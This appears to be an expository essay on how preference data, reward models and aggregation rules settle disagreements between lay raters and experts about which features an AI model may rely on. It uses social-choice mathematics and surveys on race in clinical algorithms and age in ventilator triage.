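# When lay overseers and domain experts disagree about which reasons an AI model may use

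## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Developers of AI models rely on people to judge the models' answers. Some of these people are specialists in the subject, such as physicians or lawyers, but many are not. They often have to judge a model's reasons for an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Specialists and non-specialists sometimes disagree about those reasons. One group finds it sensible to consider a property of the case, while the other thinks that property is irrelevant or forbidden.

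For example, in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict from the written facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. The court hears complaints by individuals against states, and the identity of the accused state helps with the prediction because applicants bring certain complaints more often against a small number of governments. Someone without legal training who checked such a model might see nothing wrong with its use of the state's name, since the name improves the predictions and a government's record looks like relevant background. A lawyer who saw the same accuracy figures would still object, because a judge does not decide a case on the ground that a particular government is accused.

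A feature is any property of the input or the answer that can affect a model's output or a rater's choice, such as a patient's age or the length of a reply. A legitimate reason is a feature that a given group thinks a model may properly rely on for a given task, so lawyers may consider a feature legitimate when the public does not, or the other way round. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. A proxy is a feature that a model or a person uses in place of something harder to observe, such as a postcode in place of income.

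### Preference data and reward models

Much of the human judgment that shapes a language model takes the form of simple choices, in which a rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use them. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is now part of a longer process in which developers also train on problems whose answers a program can check and use AI models for some of the comparisons.

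The usual reward model rests on a formula from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that A will win roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

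For each recorded choice, the reward model's penalty during training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training changes the scores to reduce the total penalty. If seven raters in ten pick A, the total is smallest when the gap is about 0.85, where the formula returns 0.7.

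The formula does not represent the reason for a choice or who made it. Suppose that A is both more accurate and longer than B, and that one rater picks A for its accuracy and another for its length. Their choices produce identical records. Both raise the score of A, and the reward model may come to reward accuracy, length or some mixture, depending on the other comparisons in the data. Pooling, which means training on the choices of several groups of raters as if they came from one, removes any remaining information about who preferred what. Newer methods that do without a separate reward model also lack what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a "theory of whose preferences count".

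Lambert points out that an answer that wins a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Some datasets record more than the choice. For its *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (2025), the chip company NVIDIA asked raters to justify each preference in one or two sentences.

### Labels and reasons

A label is a rater's verdict on an item. A rationale is the reason the rater gives for that verdict, either as a written explanation or as a marked part of the text or image. Two raters can agree on either one and differ on the other.

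Researchers have studied this closely in natural language inference, where a rater reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an item about an author who began a study with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The statement to judge was that these hunches were unrealistic. Two raters chose "contradiction". One thought the hunches were probably realistic because the author had evidence for them. The other noted only that the text never called them unrealistic. A third rater also relied on what the text left unsaid, but chose "neutral" because the hunches might or might not have been realistic.

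Such cases are common enough to matter. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), found that raters gave the same label with very different explanations in about 13% of their items. Hong and colleagues sorted explanations from that dataset and one other into eight kinds of reasoning. When all four raters chose the same label for an item, pairs of them gave the same kind of reason only 62% of the time in one dataset and 76% in the other. Raters who gave the same kind of reason were more likely to agree on the label than raters who chose the same label were to agree on the kind of reason. The comparison covers only four raters per dataset and depends on how finely the kinds of reasoning are divided, but it is still a reason not to assume that people who agree on an answer also agree on the reasons for it.

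A person can also keep the same label but change their reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the same people judged the same statements twice, first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. The team examined 850 pairs of judgments, all from items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photograph. In 157 pairs, the rater kept the label but gave a different reason.

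Preference data adds another difficulty because developers may not define the standard that raters should apply. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students of computer science to compare 720 pairs of chatbot replies for "quality", which they deliberately left undefined. Two students judged each pair, and each could answer that they had no preference. They gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and chose opposite replies on 19%. The students also scored each reply on its own, and the preference implied by those scores matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from how the question was asked.

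Some recorded choices may have no settled reason behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding a view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Asking raters for their reasons only partly shows what shaped their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 crowd workers stated how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 chatbot replies. The ratings were tied at least as closely to reply length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, as to measurable stand-ins for the qualities it had asked about. The reasons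 people gave for a choice matched the qualities they perceived in the reply better than they matched its measurable features. A rater who writes "I chose this because it was informative" may sincerely have that impression, partly because the reply was long. Concrete remarks were more revealing, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

### Disputes of fact, interpretation and permission

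When two people disagree about whether a model should rely on a feature, they may be disputing whether the feature reliably indicates the right answer (a dispute of fact), what it means in context (a dispute of interpretation), or whether the model may use it even if it is reliable (a dispute of permission). These disputes look alike to an observer because in each case one person accepts the feature and the other rejects it.

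A confident tone can lead to a factual dispute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A patient reading two replies about a drug may assume the more confident one is better informed, while a pharmacist who knows the correct dose can see that it is mistaken. Counting how often confident replies are right can settle whether confidence is generally a sign of accuracy.

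In another example from the human rights cases, almost all the complaints that the court had rejected on formal grounds opened with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. One dataset counted these complaints as cases without a violation. Santosh and colleagues found that inserting the single word "represented" into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation reversed the models' prediction. Expertise is relevant to such disputes because someone who knows how the court's staff draft documents can recognise that the word is a product of drafting and has no bearing on the merits.

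A hand gesture in a photograph posted online can cause a dispute of interpretation, in which one moderator sees a threat and another sees a greeting between friends. Counting cases does not help until someone has decided what the gesture meant in each photograph, which depends on who made it, for whom and where. Deciding this also takes knowledge, but it is less clear whose knowledge matters. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, treats expertise as including a perspective from which to interpret as well as factual knowledge. It cautions that experts in a uniform group may agree closely and still amplify the biases they share. High agreement among specialists is therefore weaker evidence about the meaning of a gesture than about the correct dose of a drug.

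The race of an accused person is the clearest case of a dispute of permission. Santosh and colleagues name it as a feature that can be statistically predictive but forbidden as a ground for decision, and they distinguish such features from those that are merely legally irrelevant. Two people may accept the same statistics about race and verdicts and still disagree about whether any court, or any model that advises a court, should use them.

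People disagree about whether expertise gives professionals authority over which reasons a model may use. Lawyers know better than others what the law currently forbids, but this does not settle whether the law ought to forbid it, or whether a rule made for judges should also bind a model that only forecasts their decisions. The case for deferring to professionals is that they understand the harm a prohibition can do, such as how many diagnoses a clinic would miss if a model ignored a patient's age, and that they answer for the results. But the harm and the unfairness fall largely on people outside the profession. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, add that experts whom developers consult for objective input in fact apply value-laden perspectives. Experts' knowledge of the harm a prohibition does gives them a strong claim to be heard on it, but does not by itself show whether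 that harm is worth accepting.

Asking what would end a dispute often shows what kind it is. If better figures on accuracy would bring the two sides together, they disagree about a fact. If they would still describe the same gesture or phrase differently, they disagree about its meaning. If they agree on both the fact and the meaning but one side still objects, they disagree about whether the model may use the reason. Many real disagreements are mixed. A lawyer may think it improper to use the accused state's identity and also doubt that the correlation would hold if different kinds of complaint reached the court.

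### Who counts as lay and who as expert

A lay overseer is a person without special training in the subject who rates, compares or checks a model's outputs. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are often lay overseers, as are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. A domain expert is a person with recognised training or long direct experience in the subject. Both terms are relative to the subject, so a cardiologist who rates an answer about contract law is a lay overseer.

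Researchers who recruit experts mostly look for credentials. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI models on professional tasks, required at least three years of practical experience, an examination in the field and a trial piece of work reviewed by a senior specialist. *ExpertQA* (2023), a set of questions written by specialists, required formal education in a field and three years of work in it. It recruited its 484 participants through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, so recruitment through such a platform does not make someone a lay overseer. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) uses a looser definition, under which prior experience with the rating task is enough, so someone who had compared thousands of medical answers would count as an expert without knowing any medicine.

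Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine-learning publications that mention experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion for expertise. In one of these, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The criteria they could identify were, by far, most often education or certification, profession, and time spent in the work. Researchers rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification.

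Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but said whether the raters had received training for only 18.7%. This missing information matters when comparing lay overseers with domain experts, because a gap between them may come from the instructions they received as well as from what they know.

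The people with credentials in a subject are also not always the people with direct experience of it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people label data, treats lived experience as a source of expertise alongside professional training. It cites a study in which Chicago residents with ties to the local community labelled material very differently from graduate students of social work, who had academic knowledge and training for the task. Whether a developer defines expertise by degrees or by experience determines which of these groups it treats as lay overseers, and whose readings it may record as errors. Developers also cannot find people with the relevant experience simply by recruiting from a particular demographic group, since, as *CrowdWorkSheets* notes, that experience does not always follow demographic lines.

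## How pooled preference data decides between the two groups

Suppose that a developer collects comparisons of two answers to a medical question. Answer A relies on a feature that most doctors consider improper, and answer B does not. Lay overseers prefer A 70% of the time, while domain experts prefer it only 10% of the time. Experts supply 20% of the labels, because their time is expensive. The figures are hypothetical, but they show what pooling does. Across all the labels, A wins this share of the comparisons:

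0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58

When A wins 58% of the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best with a score gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The reward model therefore favours A, even though experts reject it nine times in ten. If experts supply a share s of the labels, A wins a fraction 0.7 − 0.6s of the comparisons, so it scores higher as long as experts supply less than a third of the labels.

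The result follows from how many labels each group supplied, which often depends on cost, so the developer may never have decided that lay overseers should prevail. Each label has equal weight, so an expert who judges 500 pairs has ten times the influence of one who judges 50.

Later steps can turn a narrow win into a large one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in an idealised version of the last stage of training, the chance that the language model gives an answer grows exponentially with the answer's score. If the model was equally likely to give A or B before this stage, and the developer multiplies the scores by 10 to optimise strongly, the model ends up giving A about 96% of the time. The paper also notes that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training. A's 58% then looks the same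 as unanimous support.

### Pooling as a voting rule

The general result behind this example comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's profession is hidden context if the developer does not record it. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money.

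Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. At the scores that minimise the training penalty, an answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise a small change to its score would reduce the penalty. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that direct preference optimisation, a common method that needs no separate reward model, produces the same ranking.

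The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two answers, but with three the outcome also depends on which answers the raters saw. Suppose lay overseers supply 60% of the labels and experts 40%. Answer A uses the disputed feature, B avoids it, and C is a badly written version of B. Every lay overseer ranks them A, B, C, and every expert ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
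|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A beats each of the others head to head, yet B gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda rule. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The experts' favourite, B, therefore wins only because someone added C, an inferior copy of it. An inferior copy of A would have helped the lay overseers instead. Such copies are common, since a language model that writes several answers to one question often produces the same answer in different words. If the developer had first reduced each pair to its majority verdict, A would have won, because most people prefer it to B and to C.

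The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the lay overseers in the table falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would come first.

The ranking depends on which answers appear, however much data is collected. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally common types of user and three answers, raising the frequency of the third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although it was not the favourite of Republicans, Democrats or the remaining respondents. A modest change in how often each option appeared as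 an alternative produced a different winner.

When lay overseers and experts disagree, this tendency to favour middling options means that an answer that mentions the disputed feature but gives it little weight may beat both A and B, because neither group strongly objects to it. Sometimes that is a sensible compromise. But if the feature is dangerously misleading, or if the law forbids its use, giving it even a little weight is a mistake.

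### What comparisons do not record

A comparison does not record how strongly the rater feels. Suppose that experts supply 30% of the labels in the opening example. A's pooled rate is then 52%, so the reward model still favours A. But suppose also that every lay overseer has the same mild preference for A (a score gap of 0.85, which means choosing A 70% of the time) and every expert has the same strong preference for B (a gap of 2.20, which means choosing A 10% of the time). The average gap is then 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 2.20, or about −0.07, so averaging the strength of people's preferences would favour B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that the difference between pooled training and an average over individuals depends on how widely their preferences are spread.

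Lay overseers could also have produced the same labels if 70% of them always chose A and 30% always chose B. Anonymous data can't distinguish these populations, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average preference from such comparisons. Shirali and colleagues found that even a little information about the raters helps, such as knowing that the same person made two of the choices. Even if average strength of preference could be recovered, it may not be the right standard. A doctor may feel strongly because of what they have seen in patients, or only because of professional habit, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

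In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much pooling preferences can reduce average satisfaction. They describe the pooled reward model as a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction a model could achieve to the average the trained model does achieve. Distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who gives one answer the highest possible value and the other the lowest picks the better one about 99% of the time. Even then, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 if each person makes only one comparison. For large β, the standard method's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee, and it can be far higher when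 the developer limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

These are worst cases, and later work suggests that typical losses are smaller. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, found that the standard method can come close to the best possible average satisfaction when the answers in the training comparisons resemble those the model itself would give. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the guarantees to each of several groups when the system knows which groups a user belongs to. All three papers measure how satisfied people are, so their results do not show whether the experts in a dispute were right.

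Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the pooled labels. Pooling therefore made the model considerably less safe than the harmlessness raters would have wanted.

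They then trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. The ranges were wider for the pooled data, which revealed that raters had applied different standards, even though the data did not record those standards. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the failures to 13.4% in one version. This cautious approach suits cases where one group sees a danger that the other overlooks. It is less suitable when both answers carry risks, because a wide range shows that people disagree but not who is right.

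Training can also fail to preserve agreement between the groups. Real reward models have to generalise from features of the text, so they cannot score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the opposite order to every rater. This can happen because training minimises the total penalty across all comparisons, and fitting other comparisons may reduce that total more than fitting the unanimous one.

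### Weighting raters by competence

An obvious response is to give more weight to the people who are more likely to be right. The mathematics goes back to the French philosopher Condorcet, whose jury theorem of 1785 concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of five people is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

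The theorem supports large groups of lay overseers only under those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that adding less competent members can make a majority less accurate. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two lay overseers who are each right 60% of the time, because that majority is right only 79% of the time. It takes about forty independent lay overseers to match the expert.

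Weighted voting avoids having to choose between excluding lay overseers and letting them swamp the experts. Nitzan and Paroush studied the best rule for people with the same aims but different abilities in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). When both options are equally likely to be right at the outset and both kinds of error are equally costly, the best rule is a weighted majority. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, give the weight for a person who is right with probability p:

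weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expert's weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, and each lay overseer's weight is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Five lay overseers who all disagree with the expert have a combined weight of 2.03, so the expert prevails, but six have 2.43 and outvote the expert. The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. The expert's vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 9, while five lay votes multiply the odds against it by about 7.6 and six by about 11.4. Both cases are close, and with five opponents the expert's answer is only about 54% likely to be right.

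These weights would reverse the result of the opening example. If experts supply 20% of the labels, and each expert label has a weight of 2.20 while each lay label has a weight of 0.41, A's weighted share falls from 58% to about 35%. A rater who is right exactly half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

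Estimating p is difficult. Berend and Sapir call the assumption that everyone's competence is known very restrictive. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate competence without knowing any of the right answers. For each rater, their method estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct. A typical version starts with the majority label for each item and calculates how often each rater matches it. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seemed more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

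The Dawid-Skene method can find a minority of experts among careless raters. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other on 82% of yes-or-no items, while people who answer at random agree with anyone only half the time. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a case in which random answers outweigh the experts' answers in a majority vote, but the method identifies the experts. It also gives a case in which the method does worse than majority voting, because each worker is good at only one type of item and the method gives most of the weight to specialists in one type. A similar problem could arise if a developer gave each doctor a single reliability estimate for questions about both drug doses and patients' wishes.

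### Errors that raters share

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that agreement is a sign of accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose eight lay overseers all choose the more confident-sounding answer, which is correct 60% of the time, while two experts are each right 90% of the time. The lay overseers always agree and form the majority, so the method estimates that they are right 100% of the time. The experts match that majority on only 58% of items, so they look little better than chance. Repeating the calculation does not help, because the lay overseers' perfect agreement keeps confirming the first estimate.

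Knowing each person's true accuracy would not be enough to fix this, because the formula for the weights assumes independent errors, as Dietrich states in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*. Eight people who all follow the same cue provide only as much evidence as one person who is right 60% of the time. Their combined weight should be 0.41 rather than 3.24, so one expert should outvote any number of people who follow that cue.

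Raters can make the same errors even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions as causes that votes can have in common, and these affect experts too. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors and many expert panels rely on one body of evidence, so their votes are not independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. Ten cardiologists who learned the same outdated guideline are likewise not ten independent sources. Even a large group can then be no more reliable than the evidence its members share.

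The clearest recent measurements come from AI models acting as raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Choosing the best model from each of seven developers' families did not help, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority, but did slightly better than the majority on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In one of its examples, a difference based on 1,000 votes was statistically significant when each vote counted separately (z = 2.03) but not when each pair of answers counted once (z = 1.52).

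Human raters may share fewer errors than language models. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the models tended to agree with one another more than their student raters did, which they suggest may reflect bias and a lack of diversity. This is a problem for developers who mix human and AI labels, because a method that gives more weight to raters who agree with others would tend to give the AI raters the most weight.

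Researchers have tried two main remedies. Some model the dependence between votes directly, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does, so that votes with a common source count for less. Others use items with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited budget for such items usually helped more when spent on correcting the scores of all the AI judges than on picking out the most accurate judges.

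Testing overseers on questions with known answers would reveal the errors of the eight lay overseers in the example, but someone has to supply the answers. A laboratory result can show whether a diagnosis was right. If the answers are instead specialists' opinions, the test measures how often lay overseers agree with specialists, and it cannot reveal a mistake that the specialists share.

### When there is no fact to be right about

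All these methods assume that one of the options is correct. That is reasonable when people disagree about facts, but much less so when they disagree about which reasons a model may use. An expert may be right about drug doses 90% of the time, but nobody can measure that expert's accuracy on whether a hospital should take race into account unless people first agree on what would make that judgment correct. Nitzan and Paroush's rule is for people with identical objectives, and people often disagree about which reasons are permissible because their objectives differ.

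The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether moral judgments can be correct. It points out that a jury theorem needs only a standard that exists before the vote, such as one a society has already adopted. A developer could therefore weight lawyers' votes on what current law forbids by their past accuracy, but not their votes on whether to change the law.

The entry also discusses the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people judge political questions better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He argues that because nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, the people they exclude can properly object. The objection has some force here because the accuracy figures needed to justify giving experts extra weight are missing for the questions where the public is most likely to contest it. It has less force where a mistake could injure someone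 and experts have a good record of preventing such injuries.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest treating disagreement between raters differently depending on the task. If raters are counting how often a name appears in a document, a disagreement is a mistake to correct. If they are identifying sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so the developer should record how their answers differ. Strict instructions can produce agreement on such tasks without producing useful labels. They describe a study of television violence in which raters following detailed rules agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which most viewers would probably have found absurd.

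### Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

Majority voting can give contradictory results when a dispute involves both a question of fact and a question of permission. Suppose three people must decide whether a model that forecasts court rulings may use the identity of the accused state. They agree that the model may use this feature only if it is both reliable and permissible.

| Person | Is the feature reliable? | Is it permissible? | Should the model use it? |
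|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Statistician | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, yet a majority thinks the feature is reliable, a majority thinks it is permissible, and a majority rejects its use. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. They proved that no procedure that treats all voters alike and applies the same rule to every question can guarantee complete and consistent collective answers for every combination of individual views.

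If the group votes on the two reasons and accepts what follows from them, the model uses the feature. If the group votes directly on the verdict, the model does not use it. Ordinary preference data is closer to a vote on the verdict. If these three people compared an answer that used the feature with one that did not, the answer that used it would lose by two to one.

The developer could not tell from that record what to do if circumstances changed. If better data convinced the statistician that the feature was reliable, a majority would favour using it. If a new law convinced the crowd worker that using it was impermissible, all three would oppose it. A reward model trained on the original choices could not account for either change, because the lawyer's objection and the statistician's doubt produced identical labels.

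Asking about the two reasons separately would preserve this information and let the developer give each question to the people best placed to answer it. But who answers can decide the outcome. If all three vote on both questions, the model uses the feature. If the statistician alone decides whether the feature is reliable, or the lawyer alone decides whether it is permissible, the model does not use it, even though nobody has changed their mind.

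## Surveys of which features the public and the professions would allow

Comparisons record people's verdicts but not their reasons. Researchers can also ask people directly whether a doctor, a court or an algorithm may use a particular feature. Often they survey only the public and check the answers against a professional body's written guideline. Asking the public and professionals the same questions is a stronger comparison, because a guideline may differ from what most members of the profession think.

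### Race in clinical algorithms

Some of the formulas doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of disease or death include the patient's race. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, surveyed 1,750 US adults about this practice in September 2024. They recruited extra Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents to compare groups, and weighted the answers to represent the country.

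When respondents had to choose, 79.8% preferred that their physician use all available information, including race, and 20.1% preferred that the physician leave race out. Hispanic (30.4%) and Black (28.8%) respondents were more likely to want race left out than Asian (17.2%) or white (17.1%) respondents, but about seven in ten Hispanic and Black respondents still favoured including it.

The level of opposition depended heavily on the question:

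| What respondents objected to | Share objecting |
|---|---|
| A physician using their race without asking | 31.3% |
| Any use of their race in clinical care, whatever the circumstances | 22.0% |
| Including race among the information a physician uses | 20.1% |
| Race in a hypothetical algorithm that predicts cancer risk | 8.8% |
| A physician using their race after discussing how and why | 8.3% |

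The feature is the same in the first and last rows, but almost four times as many people objected when the physician did not ask. So for many respondents, whether race is a legitimate reason depends partly on whether the patient knows it is being used. Only 8.6% of respondents said anyone had ever told them that their race had played a part in a medical recommendation or decision. A model that reads race from a patient's record without telling the patient would be using it in the way respondents disliked most.

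Respondents were much less comfortable with some of the features that might replace race. For the cancer algorithm, 39.3% were uncomfortable with using income and 22.3% with using zip code. This is awkward for reformers who want to replace race with measures of social circumstances. The figures do not explain the discomfort. Respondents may think that income has nothing to do with cancer, or they may accept the link but fear that a hospital will treat poorer patients worse. Evidence about cancer rates could answer only the first objection.

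The American Medical Association has called for an end to the misuse of race in clinical algorithms, and kidney specialists have removed race from their standard estimates of kidney function. *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (Cleveland Manchanda, Aikens and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of US medical societies from early 2023. Of the 64 societies that answered the question, 10 had achieved their aims in campaigning against algorithms that use race as a proxy for genetic or biological ancestry, 22 were working towards this, and 12 had not considered the matter. Two thirds of the state and specialty societies did not reply, and those already active on the issue may have been more likely to respond.

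The profession is also divided. In 2021 a US government health agency asked for comments on race in health care algorithms and received 42 responses, 16 of them from professional organisations. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, found that some respondents wanted to remove race and others wanted to keep it in certain models. One professional organisation warned that omitting race from some surgical risk models would give patients inaccurate estimates. It added that if the models understated the risks for patients from minority groups, surgeons' results would look worse than expected, and surgeons might avoid those patients. Some respondents considered social measures essential, while others considered them too poorly recorded to be useful.

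The public and the medical societies may disagree less than the figures suggest, because they answered different questions. The societies object to using race as a stand-in for biology. Members of the public were asked whether a physician should have "all available information", including race, and that wording may lead people to assume the information improves the decision. Someone could want their doctor to know their race, perhaps because it affects how other people treat them, and still reject a formula that adds a fixed correction for it. Part of the remaining dispute is factual, since specialists who want race removed often doubt that it adds reliable information about an individual. Diao and colleagues say that patients' preferences cannot settle the matter without evidence on accuracy, equity and outcomes.

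Physicians' views have varied with their experience. *Is race medically relevant?* (Snipes, Sellers and colleagues, 2011) reports on ten focus groups held in five US cities in 2005 and 2006, with 40 Black and 50 white physicians in separate groups. Each group discussed a 57-year-old woman with diabetes and untreated high blood pressure who smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day. The description omitted her race. The moderator asked what else the physicians would want to know, and then whether her race mattered.

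Both sets of physicians put her medical history first. All five groups of Black physicians then discussed at length why her race was important, while only four white physicians in total argued that it was. Many Black physicians said race would affect which drugs they chose and how aggressively they treated her. They also linked it to whether she could afford her prescriptions and what she believed about her illness. Most white physicians thought she needed aggressive treatment whatever her race, and some worried about generalising or causing offence.

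These physicians had similar qualifications, so a developer who consulted "the experts" could have received either answer depending on which physicians it invited. But 73% of the Black physicians had mostly Black patients, compared with only 20% of the white physicians. The study was small and did not use a random sample. White physicians may also have been more reluctant to discuss race, although the researchers gave each group a moderator of its own race to reduce this problem.

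Black physicians were more willing than white physicians to consider race, but Black members of the public objected to its use more often than white members did. One possible explanation is that the physicians were thinking about how they would use race themselves, often as a reason to ask further questions, while members of the public had to imagine how any doctor might use it. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two are almost twenty years apart.

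### Age as a proxy in ventilator triage

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals prepared for triage, which means deciding who receives treatment when there is not enough for everyone. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked the British public which facts about a patient should affect who gets a ventilator. They compared the answers with the guidance the British Medical Association (BMA) had given doctors on the same question.

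In the first survey, in June 2020, 525 people typed up to five features that it would be wrong to ignore and up to five that it would be wrong to consider. The features they most often said it would be wrong to ignore were age (81% of respondents), general health (73%) and prospects of recovery (72%). They most often ruled out race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%), but 19% ruled out age.

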